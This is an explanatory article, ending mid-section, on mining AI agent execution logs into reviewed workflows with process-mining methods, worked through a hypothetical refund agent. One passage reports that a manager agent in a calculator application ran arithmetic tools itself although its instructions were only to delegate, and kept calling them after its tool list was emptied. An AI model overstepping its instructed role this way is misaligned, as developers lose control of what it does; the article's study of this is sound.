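# Replacing AI agent discretion with reviewed workflows mined from execution logs

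## Agents, event logs and the idea of mining a procedure

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, carries out a task by operating other software. A developer gives the model a set of tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search a database, send an email or make a payment. The model reads the request, calls a tool with some arguments, reads the result and chooses the next call. This loop runs until the model marks the task as complete or the program reaches a step limit. An agent that handles refund requests for a shop might look up the order, compare it with the returns policy, check the customer's account for signs of fraud, and then issue or decline the refund.

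The model makes these choices afresh on every run, even after thousands of similar requests. Agent discretion is this freedom to choose, during a run, which action comes next and with what arguments. A workflow is a procedure whose steps and branches people fix before the run and which ordinary software carries out. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* similarly describes workflows as following "predefined code paths" and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A workflow may still call a model, for example to judge whether a customer's message describes a damaged item, but the call happens at a fixed point and the surrounding software determines what follows from the answer.

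An agent that repeats a task leaves a record of each run. Several research groups now propose turning these records into a workflow that people can review and software can execute. The software would call a model only where the task still needs judgement.

### Why organisations want the conversion

Cost is the best-measured motive for replacing agents with workflows. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) says that agents "repeatedly rediscover procedures they have already executed", and the operator pays each time. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings in AppWorld, a simulated environment of nine everyday apps, using three kinds of request: moving a phone alarm, following musicians of a given genre, and deleting songs by release year. A language model read the traces of an agent's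 successful runs and wrote a workflow for each kind. On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent succeeded 29 times. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

Building the workflow also costs money, so the conversion pays off only after enough runs. If C is the cost of the traces and the compilation, a the cost of an agent run and r the cost of a workflow run, the break-even point is C / (a − r) runs. For the alarm task, C was $0.063, a was $0.001573 and r was $0.000034, which gives 41 runs; the other two tasks needed 31 and 50. The test conditions were favourable, because the new cases had different users, dates and data but repeated requests already in the traces. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The amounts are also tiny, since the agent ran on a cheap model at a fraction of a cent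 per task. The saving matters to an organisation that handles a request very often or whose agent runs on a more expensive model.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes such an organisation, the networking division of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where agents deal with tens of thousands of incidents a month. At launch, a free agent handled nearly all of them. Eight months later, fully fixed workflows handled about 45%, workflows with some model calls about 30%, and free agents the remaining quarter. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik presents these figures as observations of one platform without a control group, so some of the fall in cost may have other causes, but they show that the conversion can work outside a benchmark.

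Organisations also want the same case to get the same treatment. Malik puts the reproducibility of agent runs at roughly 50%, against 100% for fixed logic. The agent's one failure in the AppWorld test is a minor example of inconsistency. It followed the correct procedure, moving the right alarm to the right time and switching off the others, but returned "22:30" as its answer when the task called for an empty one. It had handled this convention correctly elsewhere. Inconsistency is more serious when a shop refunds one customer and declines another with an identical claim, and the shop may have to explain the difference.

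*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported mature governance for autonomous agents. An auditor can use a log to reconstruct what an agent did, but can read in a workflow what the software will do, including every branch and every point at which it calls a model. García-Carrasco and colleagues claim only that their workflows can be inspected in this way, which they write "does not make the workflow correct".

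Not every agent is a candidate for replacement by a workflow. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and counts customer support among their natural uses because conversations can change direction. In the same guide, Anthropic notes that code can handle actions such as issuing refunds. Refund handling may therefore need a model for the conversation, but perhaps not for the payment procedure.

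### Process mining and robotic process automation

The idea of deriving a procedure from records of its execution is older than language models. In the 1990s many companies ran workflow management systems, programs that routed work between employees according to a model drawn up in advance. *Workflow Mining*, by van der Aalst, Weijters and Maruster, observed that creating this model took lengthy discussions with workers and managers, and that the result typically differed from what people actually did. In early 1999 Wil van der Aalst had proposed inferring the model from records of the work instead. His proposal gave the field its name, process mining, and its definition, "distilling a structured process description from a set of real executions".

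The records came from business software, which stores an entry whenever someone approves an invoice or ships an order. Regulation added to the demand for process mining. *Process Mining Manifesto* cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting and the Basel II rules for banks as signs of growing concern with compliance. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues wrote it for a task force that the IEEE, an association of engineers, had set up in 2009. By 2025, more than 50 vendors sold process-mining software to customers in manufacturing, finance, healthcare and the public sector, according to *No AI Without PI!* (van der Aalst, 2025). Van der Aalst also works for one of these vendors, Celonis.

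Two operations matter for agents. Process discovery uses an algorithm to build a process model from records, with no prior description of the process. Conformance checking compares records with a model to find where they differ. For example, if the refund procedure requires a fraud check before any payment, conformance checking flags any run in which payment came before the check. The manifesto lists a third operation, enhancement, which uses records to repair or extend an existing model.

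Process mining mostly produced diagrams for managers to study, while robotic process automation (RPA) produced software that does the work. An RPA tool records the steps a person takes on screen, and a software robot replays them through the same user interface. El-Gharib and Amyot (2022), in *Robotic Process Automation Using Process Mining*, describe four stages of an RPA project: assess which work to automate, program and test the robot, put it into service, and monitor it. They found 32 studies that used process mining in RPA, all published since 2018. Process mining was attractive mainly for the assessment stage, where companies had relied on interviews and on watching people work.

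Recorded clicks are poor material for mining a procedure, though. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs*, print a sample in which a worker copies student records from a spreadsheet into a web form. Copying the first student's record takes 24 interactions. For the second, the worker fills in the fields in a different order and copies the wrong country before correcting it. Nothing in the recording marks where one student ends and the next begins. Leno and colleagues also point out that ordinary discovery algorithms recover the order of steps, whereas a robot must also know which output feeds which input, as with the date that the worker retyped from 11/04/1986 to 11-04-1986. This gap matters just as much for agents. The robots also broke easily, which Malik attributes to recordings that captured surface actions without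 the reasoning or data flow behind them.

Agent logs are easier to interpret than click logs because agents call tools by name and with explicit arguments. Like click logs, though, they contain steps the procedure doesn't need, because agents retry failed calls, read documentation and look up facts they never use. El Yadouni and Li compiled one payment task with 34 recorded calls into a workflow with 11.

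### The refund log

A trace is the ordered record of one run. Each entry in it is an event, and the event's activity is the label for the step, such as "issue refund". An event may also include a time, the arguments of the call, the result and the cost. An event log is a collection of traces of the same kind of task. A process model is a formal description of which sequences of activities are allowed.

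A hypothetical refund agent has five activities: look up order (L), check policy (P), check fraud (F), refund (R) and decline (D). Its log holds ten traces, which reduce to three distinct sequences when only the activity labels are kept.

| Trace | Runs | Steps in order |
|---|---|---|
| LPFR | 5 | look up order, check policy, check fraud, refund |
| LFPR | 3 | look up order, check fraud, check policy, refund |
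| LPFD | 2 | look up order, check policy, check fraud, decline |

Some of the agent's behaviour looks settled. Every run starts with the lookup, makes both checks and ends in either a refund or a decline. The order of the checks varies, which suggests that neither depends on the other's result. Of the seven runs that begin LPF, five end in a refund and two in a decline, so the order of steps cannot have determined the outcome. It must depend on data that the labels leave out, perhaps an expired return period or a suspicious account. All three runs that checked fraud first ended in a refund, but this is weak evidence for a rule, because with two declines in ten runs, three runs picked at random would all be refunds about half the time.

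### A Petri net for the refund agent

Process models come in several notations. Many companies draw BPMN diagrams, a standardised form of flowchart, and many tools display a directly-follows graph, which has an arrow from one activity to another if the second immediately followed the first in at least one trace. Much of the theory uses Petri nets, which date from Carl Adam Petri's 1962 doctoral dissertation, according to IEEE's *Petri nets*.

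A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes, with arrows running from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Places hold tokens, and the distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, is the current state of the case. A transition may fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. If m is the marking before transition t fires, the marking afterwards is m − in(t) + out(t), where in(t) is one token on each input place of t and out(t) is one token on each output place.

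For the refund agent, each activity becomes a transition, and six places connect them.

| Transition | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| L, look up order | start | policy due, fraud due |
| P, check policy | policy due | policy done |
| F, check fraud | fraud due | fraud done |
| R, refund | policy done, fraud done | end |
| D, decline | policy done, fraud done | end |

A case begins with a single token on "start", so only L can fire. L produces two tokens, and P and F can then fire in either order. Neither R nor D can fire until both checks are done, because each needs a token from both "done" places. Whichever fires first uses up those tokens, so the net cannot both refund and decline the same request. The net is also sound, which is a sensible requirement for a model that will become a program. In the literature, soundness means that a case can always reach the end,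 that no stray tokens remain when it does, and that every transition can fire in some case.

The net allows four sequences: the three in the log and LFPD, in which the agent checks fraud first and then declines. No run in the log followed LFPD. Allowing it seems sensible, since a shop that may check fraud first must surely be able to decline afterwards, but that judgement is based on knowledge about refunds, not on the ten traces. The gap between observed and allowed behaviour grows quickly with the size of the process. As van der Aalst and colleagues point out in their early paper, ten steps that can happen in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences, and no realistic log contains them all.

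### From traces to a running workflow

The process of turning traces into a running workflow is fairly standard. Engineers record the runs and turn them into a usable event log by dropping failed retries and giving the same step the same label everywhere. A discovery algorithm builds a process model from the log. Analysts then measure the model's fitness (how much of the observed behaviour it can reproduce) and its precision (how little it allows beyond that). The model contains only the order of steps, so a compiler, which may be a program or a language model, adds how data passes between steps and the conditions at each branch. The result is a compiled workflow. Any step that a language model still answers at run time is a residual model decision. People review the workflow before it goes into service. After that, conformance checking compares live runs with the model, and a fallback hands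 cases that the workflow does not cover to an unconstrained agent or a person. Policies and tools change over time, which is known as concept drift, so somebody has to keep the workflow up to date.

The recent systems cover much of this route but mostly do not use the classical discovery algorithms. García-Carrasco and colleagues have a language model read the traces and write the workflow. El Yadouni and Li also use a model, with the rule that one call must precede another only if it supplied a value the other used. They argue that order alone is not enough evidence, since an agent may happen to make two independent calls in succession. In both systems a model still exercises considerable discretion, but only once, before deployment, when a reviewer has time to examine the result.

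It is not settled whether that is enough to let the result act. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda for process mining with agents, states that the field has yet to define "what mined event evidence should authorize action". The refund agent's ten traces give some evidence on whether both checks must come before a payment, but almost none on when to decline, how much to pay or what to do with a request unlike any of the ten. This leaves open which of the agent's decisions people can fix in advance, what evidence they need to do so, and how much safer the agent would be.

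## Turning agent traces into a usable event log

The refund log was tidy from the start, with ten runs of one task, five labels and no wasted steps. Recordings of real agents are messier. The table below shows an invented raw version of one LPFR run.

| Call | Arguments | Result | Event in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_docs | orders | instructions | none (documentation) |
| get_order | A-1O7 | not found | none (failed attempt) |
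| get_order | A-107 | shoes, $40 | look up order |
| get_address | customer 52 | street and city | none (result never used) |
| get_policy | shoes | 30 days | check policy |
| get_risk | customer 52 | low | check fraud |
| get_order | A-107 | shoes, $40 | none (identical repeat) |
| pay_refund | A-107, $40 | paid | refund |

To turn eight calls into four events, somebody has to decide which calls share a label and which to delete. Those decisions limit what a discovery algorithm can find later.

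*COMPASS*, by Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, describes a five-phase method for improving an agent's prompt: plan the project, collect runs, convert them into an event log, analyse the log with process mining, and rewrite the prompt. The conversion also attaches a measure of success to each run. Analysts can then merge low-level events, add information such as the type of error, or split the log into subsets. The method produces a better prompt rather than a workflow, but mining a workflow requires the same kind of log.

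### What the recording leaves out

Many systems log the arguments of a tool call but not its result. The published recordings from AppWorld also lack results. AppWorld is the simulated environment in which García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their workflows. It gives an agent 457 functions and checks the state of the apps afterwards to determine whether the agent succeeded. The recordings that El Yadouni and Li used cover 56 kinds of request, with three runs of each. They also hide login tokens, the temporary keys that an app issues when a user signs in. All of them come from one agent, so they may reflect its habits as much as the needs of the tasks.

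Without the result of the fraud check, nobody could work out from the refund log when the agent declines a refund. Missing results also make it harder to tell whether a later call used a value from an earlier one, and a compiler needs that evidence to fix the order of steps. Masking can cause a similar problem. A company has good reason to hide passwords and card numbers, but if it replaces them all with the same placeholder, readers can't tell which values match. Giving each value its own numbered placeholder throughout a run keeps it secret and still shows where it recurs. El Yadouni and Li used such placeholders to hide variables in T1, a set of artificial travel-booking dialogues.

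For AppWorld, they tried to recover the missing results by replaying 168 runs, which was possible because the simulator always responds to the same call in the same way. Excluding documentation lookups, only 44% of the calls succeeded on replay. Some of the others had also failed in the original run, for example because the agent had not yet logged in. Replaying the calls also meant guessing which token belonged in each masked slot, with preference given to one issued by the same app. The replay recovered 563 links between a login and a later call, but none through any other kind of identifier. A shop cannot repeat last month's refunds to see what the payment system returned, so it has to record the results the first time.

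Some information rarely reaches the log. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. A log may therefore show that the refund agent paid out $400, but not whether it was allowed to do so without approval.

### Grouping runs by intent

Process discovery assumes that all the traces in a log are attempts at the same kind of task. Suppose the refund log also contained exchange requests, which begin with the same order lookup and policy check. A discovery algorithm would combine the two into one model where the same first steps can lead to either a payment or a shipment. The branch would look like a choice by the agent, although the customers had asked for different things.

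El Yadouni and Li use a program to group similar conversations. It turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedded text is the customer's request, which counts double, followed by the agent's reasoning and tool calls in order. The program then keeps joining the most similar groups until no two groups have an average similarity of at least 0.45. Groups with fewer than five conversations are not compiled. A separate check splits conversations that contain more than one request. The settings favour too many groups over too few, because splitting one task into two groups still produces valid workflows, while mixing different tasks in one group contaminates the result.

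They tested the method on 720 T1 dialogues from nine travel domains. It produced 50 groups, which held about half of the dialogues. The purity was 0.930, meaning that 93% of the grouped dialogues belonged to the most common domain in their group. Purity is easy to inflate, since a group of one is always pure, so they also reported the adjusted Rand index. This looks at every pair of dialogues and asks whether two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart:

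adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0; the result here was 0.235. The groups rarely mixed domains, but they split each domain into many pieces. A compiler may need that split, because a domain such as hotels contains several different tasks. However, the nine domain labels are not enough to check whether the pieces match those tasks. The few groups that did mix domains contained dialogues that began the same way, as refunds and exchanges do.

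These figures do not reproduce. El Yadouni and Li no longer have the version of the data that produced them, and the closest rerun gave 12 groups with a purity of 0.548. They call intent discovery "the least-supported component" of their work. A business that already sorts requests by type, such as through a web form, would do better to use those categories.

### Choosing the labels

The simplest way to label a step is by a fixed rule. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) applies such rules to twelve public datasets. If a message contains a tool call, its label is the name of the function. Otherwise the program looks for an action tag in the text, such as "click", and then for a command in a block of code. If it finds neither, it combines the sender's role with the type of content, as in "assistant: text". The resulting sets are small, with 6 to 42 labels each.

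| Dataset | What the agent does | Where the label comes from | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | operates phone apps | type of action, such as click or scroll | 6 |
| Mind2Web | navigates websites | action tag in the text | 7 |
| SWE-smith | fixes software | function name | 9 |
| SWE-agent | fixes software | command category, such as search or edit, plus message type | 24 |
| tau2-bench telecom | serves phone customers | function name | 42 |

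The rules always turn the same recordings into the same log, so a reviewer can check the rules. But Cho and colleagues had to adapt them to each dataset, which takes knowledge of the domain, and they leave automatic labelling to future work.

The refund log shows how much depends on the level of detail. Here are its ten runs under four labelling schemes:

| Labels | Distinct sequences | Consequence |
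|---|---|---|
| read, write | 1 | a refund and a decline look the same |
| look up, check, refund, decline | 2 | two policy checks and no fraud check would look normal |
| the five original activities | 3 | the amount and the reason for the outcome are missing |
| the five activities plus the order number | 10 | no two runs are alike |

The coarsest labeling scheme makes the log look most regular, but it is also the least useful for writing a procedure. El Yadouni and Li saw this with an AppWorld request to update a music playlist from a to-do list. Their export gave the same label to the functions for showing a playlist, adding a song and removing a song. It also dropped the song and playlist identifiers. The log no longer showed whether the agent had added or removed songs, and the compiler returned no workflow.

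High fitness does not show that the labels are good. Cho and colleagues compared labels at several levels of detail, the coarsest recording only who sent each message. Their models reproduced at least 99.9% of the behaviour in unseen runs at every level, even with only two labels. Detail mattered more when they used the models to predict which runs would fail. On four datasets where the coarsest scheme left three labels or fewer, a finer scheme raised the probability of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one by 5 to 20 percentage points.

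A function name alone can also be too coarse, because the same command may do different things. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,000 runs of coding agents. The command "cat" normally displays a file, but it can overwrite one when followed by a redirection symbol. An agent may run a test to locate a bug before changing the code, or to validate the fix afterwards. Two of the researchers and a language model independently assigned each command to a phase of the work, and the two researchers settled the disagreements. They then turned the results into a rule that considers whether the file is a test and whether the agent has already made a patch, so software could apply it to every run without further human judgement.

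Some recordings contain no function names. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could see only an agent's chat messages. They had a language model read all the conversations, list the activities and assign one to each reply, so that "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" received the same label. This gave 46 activities for an airline agent, whereas Cho and colleagues got 17 from the airline part of an earlier version of the same benchmark. Lin and colleagues allowed 12 conversations of at most six replies each, so each activity occurred fewer than two times on average. Such fine labels suit their purpose of finding as many places as possible to test the agent, but they are less suitable for finding a recurring procedure.

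Another weakness of labels from a model is that the same recording can yield different labels and boundaries depending on who or what labels it, as Wang and colleagues point out. They also warn that records in a common format can differ in meaning. For example, "refund" may mean a completed payment in one system and a request for approval in another.

For agents built from several model calls, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) identifies activities without hand-written rules or model-written labels. It treats calls as the same activity if they share a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This needs no configuration for each agent, but it can't distinguish between activities that share a prompt.

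### Separating required steps from noise

Once the steps have labels, those that the procedure does not need can be removed. El Yadouni and Li's compiler classifies each action as essential, recovery, exploratory, redundant, dead output, policy required or unknown. A dead output is a result that, as far as the trace shows, contributes to no later argument, decision or part of the final answer, such as the customer's address in the raw refund run. The compiler removes a step only if there is positive evidence that it is unnecessary, so unknown actions stay in the log.

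The trace may not show everything that matters, though. The refund agent's payment call contains an order number and an amount, but nothing from the fraud check. If the model used the fraud score without mentioning it, the check looks as useless as the address lookup, but deleting it would remove the shop's protection. The "policy required" label can be used to keep such a step, but only by someone who knows the policy.

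Repeated calls are the hardest to classify. An agent that calls a search function three times may be correcting a mistake, or it may need three different things. The number of calls is the same in both cases, so El Yadouni and Li compare the arguments:

- If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, the earlier calls are failed attempts, and the compiler keeps only the last one.
- If the arguments differ systematically, as with one search per song, the calls are genuine repetition, and the workflow needs all of them.
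- If only a page number goes up while the query stays the same, the calls form a loop through a long list.

In the playlist task, the agent searched for songs up to seven times in a run, with a different query each time, and the compiler kept every search. The agent also fetched the list of to-do projects twice with identical arguments and never used the result, so the compiler dropped both calls.

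The rule for removing identical repeats strongly affects how many calls remain in the log. The three playlist runs contained 106 calls, of which 36 were documentation lookups. Of the other 70, a cautious reading of the rule kept 59, while a strict reading, which removed every identical repeat, kept 45. The strict reading can remove meaningful calls when something has changed between the repeats. For example, an agent that reads an order, pays the refund and reads the order again is checking its work. Merging two identical payment calls is riskier still, because the second may be a harmless retry or a double refund, and the merged event would hide which it was.

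El Yadouni and Li also measured how much of a typical recording is removable, counting documentation lookups and identical repeats within a run. Across the 56 AppWorld scenarios, which contain 14,128 calls, the median scenario had 51.4% removable calls. The middle half of the scenarios ranged from 41.9% to 74.1%, and the full range was 12.1% to 99.3%. The researchers prefer the median to the overall total because a few scenarios repeat a single read hundreds of times.

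The count misses unused reads with varying arguments, retries with small corrections and loops through pages. It also overcounts waste by including second reads that the agent made to verify a change. It measures calls that a workflow could leave out, not money saved. About half is a reasonable estimate for this one agent in AppWorld, but an agent that already knows its tools would have fewer documentation lookups to remove.

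### Intended and unintended variation

Clean runs of the same task still differ, and some of those differences should not go into the workflow. Fournier, Limonad and David's *Agentic AI Process Observability* distinguishes decision points, where the developer's instructions call for a choice, from variation points, where runs diverge only because the model behaves inconsistently. In the refund log, the split between refund and decline is a decision point, while the order of the two checks is a variation point unless the shop's instructions give a reason to prefer one order in some cases.

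To isolate the second kind of split, they ran a calculator application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, so the input could not explain any difference between the runs. The application had three agents: one to break up expressions, one to calculate and a manager to delegate the work. Each activity label combined the agent's name with the tool's name.

This choice of label revealed that in most runs the manager used the arithmetic tools itself, although its instructions were only to delegate. Labels with the tool name alone would have hidden this fault by showing only a correct sequence of operations. The log also contained calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses. The formula had no parentheses, but the model sometimes added them.

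At one split, either the calculator or the manager carried out the addition after division. Fournier and colleagues used a language model to search the application's instructions for a rule that matched this split. The model returned the prescribed order of operations as implying the split, but that instruction explains only why addition follows division and does not specify which agent should do it. The example suggests that a model can help find the relevant instruction, but a developer still has to check whether it covers the whole difference. Here the developers first gave the manager an empty list of tools, which did not entirely stop its tool calls. The calls stopped after the developers made the wording of the task and the manager's description stricter.

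Even 290 runs gave little data on this split, because only 122 reached it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that one run in a hundred takes, you need 299 runs through the split, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Fournier and colleagues estimated that reaching that number would take over 400 more runs of the application.

### What failed runs contribute

García-Carrasco and colleagues mined only successful runs. This helps avoid automating failures, and the resulting log is simpler. For the SWE-agent coding data, Cho and colleagues obtained a model with 9 states from the successful runs and one with 25 from the failed runs, which included rare commands and erratic exploration. Part of the difference may come from sample size, because about 84% of the runs failed.

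Comparing failed runs with successful ones can reveal which behaviour precedes failure. Dorsch and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database of companies and their suppliers. They asked it 69 questions ten times each, for 690 runs. The agent went straight from searching to writing a query, without first examining how the data was organised, 14% of the time in failed runs and 9% of the time in successful ones. The agent itself judged which runs succeeded, so the comparison depends on how accurate those judgements were.

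They then added rules about permitted actions to the prompt, and premature queries fell from 10% to 5% of cases. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose for all but the most complex questions, where it fell from 0.20 to 0.16. Dorsch and colleagues attribute this drop to the fixed steps, which made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. Liu and colleagues also found more repetition and backtracking in the runs where coding agents failed to fix the problem. The log must include failed runs as well as successful ones to allow such comparisons and to help decide which warning signs should trigger a fallback.

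For some purposes, keeping only successful runs loses little information. Cho and colleagues gave a language model a description of past behaviour and asked it to predict a shop agent's next step. It was right 52.2% of the time when the description drew on all runs and 50.3% when it drew on successful runs only. But that test measures how well a model predicts ordinary steps, so it provides little evidence about how well a model recognises trouble.

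The definition of success also needs care. If the shop counted a run as successful only when it ended in a refund, the filter would remove the two LPFD runs, and a workflow mined from the remaining eight would have no way to decline a request.

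## How discovery algorithms build a process model

Once the log contains only labelled events, most discovery algorithms begin by counting how often one activity comes directly after another. In the refund log, the policy check directly follows the order lookup in five LPFR runs and two LPFD runs, so the count for L–P is 7. These are all the counts, with the earlier activity on the left:

| | P | F | R | D |
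|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

R and D have no rows because nothing follows them.

The zero for P–D means that no run declined a request straight after the policy check. The shop may forbid this, or ten runs may have been too few to include an example. The log can't show which explanation is right, because it contains only sequences that happened and none marked as wrong. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that examples of permitted sequences alone are in general not enough to identify the full set, however many there are. Every discovery algorithm therefore has to make assumptions about sequences that aren't in the log.

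### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm, which van der Aalst, Weijters and Maruster introduced in *Workflow Mining*, was the first that could discover steps that may happen in either order. It ignores the size of the counts and looks only at whether they are zero. This gives three kinds of relation between activities:

| Relation | Condition | Pairs in the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| causal (→) | the second directly follows the first in some run, never the reverse | L→P, L→F, P→R, F→R, F→D |
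| parallel (‖) | each directly follows the other in some run | P‖F |
| unrelated (#) | neither ever directly follows the other | L#R, L#D, P#D, R#D |

The algorithm then builds a Petri net with one transition per activity. It creates a place between a set of activities A and a set B if every member of A causes every member of B and the members within each set are unrelated. It keeps only the largest such pairs. For the refund log, that leaves four places between the start and the end:

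- from L to P
- from L to F
- from P to R
- from F to R or D

L leads to two separate places because P and F are parallel. R and D share the place after F because they are unrelated.

This is the net from the first section with one arrow missing. In that net, a decline took one token from "policy done" and one from "fraud done". Here it takes only the token that the fraud check produced, because P→D does not hold. When a case follows LPFD, which is in the log, it reaches the end with a token left between P and R. The net also allows a decline straight after the fraud check, before the policy check. The net is therefore not sound. Software that executed it could mark a request as declined and still keep the case open for a refund that can no longer happen.

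A single LFPD run would repair the net, because P→D would then hold and D would join R in the place after P. The algorithm assumes that whenever one activity can directly follow another, the log contains at least one example, as Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros explain in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm*. If the log meets this condition and has no errors, the algorithm can recover a large class of nets exactly. The condition is far less demanding than containing every possible sequence, since ten steps that can happen in any order have only 90 ordered pairs. The refund log still doesn't meet it, because it has only seven of the eight pairs that the net in the first section allows.

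Retries cause a different failure. If one run contains two fraud checks in a row, the algorithm treats the fraud check (F) as parallel to itself and can't connect it to any place. The transition for F then has no inputs, so it can fire at any moment and any number of times, and no refund has to wait for it. The algorithm also can't represent an optional step, because that requires a silent transition, which moves tokens without corresponding to any event. Agent logs are full of retries and skipped steps, and when Cho and colleagues ran the alpha algorithm on ten sets of agent traces, its nets reproduced at most 63% of the behaviour.

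### The heuristics miner

Weijters and colleagues designed the heuristics miner for logs with errors and gaps. It uses the size of the counts to score how strongly the log supports an arrow from one activity to another:

dependency(a, b) = (|a > b| − |b > a|) / (|a > b| + |b > a| + 1)

Here |a > b| is the number of times b comes directly after a. The score lies between −1 and 1. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps the score closer to 0 when there are few observations. If b comes directly after a five times and the reverse never happens, the score is 0.83; with fifty times, it is 0.98.

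For the two checks, the score is (7 − 3) / (7 + 3 + 1) = 4/11, or 0.36. The policy check often comes first, but the three runs in the opposite order are evidence against a dependency. The score for L–P is 7/8, or 0.875. The other positive scores are 0.83 for F–R, 0.75 for both L–F and P–R, and 0.67 for F–D.

The miner first connects each activity to its strongest predecessor and strongest successor, whatever their scores, because every activity except the first must have a cause and every activity except the last must lead to another. P's strongest successor is R, since F scores only 0.36. This produces five arrows: L–P, L–F, P–R, F–R and F–D.

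Three thresholds then determine whether to add further arrows. By default, an extra arrow needs a dependency score above 0.9, at least three observations, and a score within 0.05 of the best one already accepted. Exceeding 0.9 takes at least ten observations, even when no case contradicts the arrow, so no arrow in the refund log would pass on its own score.

A second formula separates steps that must both happen from alternatives. If a leads to both b and c, the miner computes:

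(|b > c| + |c > b|) / (|a > b| + |a > c| + 1)

After the lookup, the two checks score (7 + 3) / (7 + 3 + 1), or 0.91. This is above the default limit of 0.1, so both must happen. After the fraud check, refund and decline score 0, so they are alternatives.

The five arrows match the alpha algorithm's causal pairs, so the model has the same fault. Nothing connects the policy check to a decline, and the heuristics miner has no general guarantee of soundness that would prevent this. Adding one LFPD run repairs the alpha net, because the alpha algorithm treats a single observation as conclusive, but it does not repair this model. A single observation counts for almost nothing under the heuristics miner's default settings. The score for P–D rises only to 1/2, and P and D both already have stronger neighbours.

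Lower thresholds let rare behaviour into the model, but also errors. Weijters and colleagues generated 1,000 runs from a known process with two exceptional routes, one taken 25 times and the other 20. The algorithm missed both routes at its default settings and found both at looser ones. With errors in 5% of the runs, it still found both at the looser settings, but also added a false connection based on seven observations. A slightly higher threshold would have removed only the false connection. The researchers could tell it was false because they had written the process themselves, but an analyst with a real log does not know whether a rare sequence is an exception or an error. For an agent, the exceptional routes may include the most important ones, such as sending a suspicious claim to a person.

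The heuristics miner handles retries better than the alpha algorithm. It uses a separate score for an activity that follows itself, |a > a| / (|a > a| + 1), so a repeated fraud check becomes a loop and stays connected to the steps around it.

### The inductive miner

The inductive miner, which dates from 2013, starts from the whole log and divides it into smaller ones. At each stage it draws the directly-follows graph and looks for a cut, which is a way of dividing the activities into groups. It tries four kinds in this order:

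1. **Exclusive choice:** no arrows run between the groups.
2. **Sequence:** a path leads from every activity in an earlier group to every activity in a later one, and no path leads back.
3. **Parallel:** every activity in one group has arrows to and from every activity in the others, and each group contains a possible first step and a possible last step.
4. **Loop:** one group contains all the first and last steps, and the other groups lead from its end back to its start.

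The miner splits the log along the cut and repeats the search on each part until only single activities remain. The refund log needs three cuts:

| Log to divide | Cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all ten runs | sequence | L, then P and F, then R and D |
| PF seven times, FP three times | parallel | P and F in either order |
| R eight times, D twice | exclusive choice | R or D |

The missing P–D pair does not prevent the sequence cut, which requires only a path from P to D, because there is a path through F. The final model is a process tree, a nested structure in which L comes first, then P and F in either order, then R or D. It allows the same four sequences as the net in the first section, including the unobserved LFPD.

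A process tree is always sound because it is built from blocks that cannot get stuck or leave a token behind. The smallest block is a single activity, which simply starts and ends. Larger blocks combine smaller ones in ways that preserve these properties. In a sequence, each block finishes before the next begins. In a choice, only one block starts. In a parallel block, all of them start, and the process continues only after all of them finish. In a loop, the main block finishes before the case either leaves or goes round again. The heuristics miner and the alpha algorithm add connections one by one, without a structure that ensures the connections work together.

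A model can be sound and still do the wrong thing, such as paying the refund before either check. The inclusion of LFPD also follows from assuming nested blocks. That happens to suit this shop, but if another shop had a reason to decline only when the fraud check came last, the same assumption would add a route that nobody had approved.

Some processes do not fit into nested blocks. For example, the refund agent might look up either a card payment or a voucher at the start, then refund by the same method at the end. A tree with two independent choices would also allow a card purchase to be refunded as a voucher. To prevent this, the tree would need a copy of all the steps in between for each payment method, and the miner that builds the tree does not produce such copies. The heuristics miner has an extra test for these distant links. It measures how often one activity is eventually followed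 by another, and adds an arrow between them if the model so far would let a case skip the second activity.

If the inductive miner finds no cut, it needs a fallback rule. The crudest rule allows the remaining activities in any order and any number of times, which process miners call a flower model. The basic algorithm can therefore always produce a model that reproduces every run in the log, but sometimes only by dropping most of the constraints. Cho and colleagues saw this with agent traces, where the inductive miner's nets reproduced almost everything, largely because they were so permissive.

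### The last-activity automaton

Cho and colleagues predict next steps and failures with a finite-state machine, also called an automaton. The machine is always in exactly one state and moves to another when an event arrives. The researchers build it in three steps.

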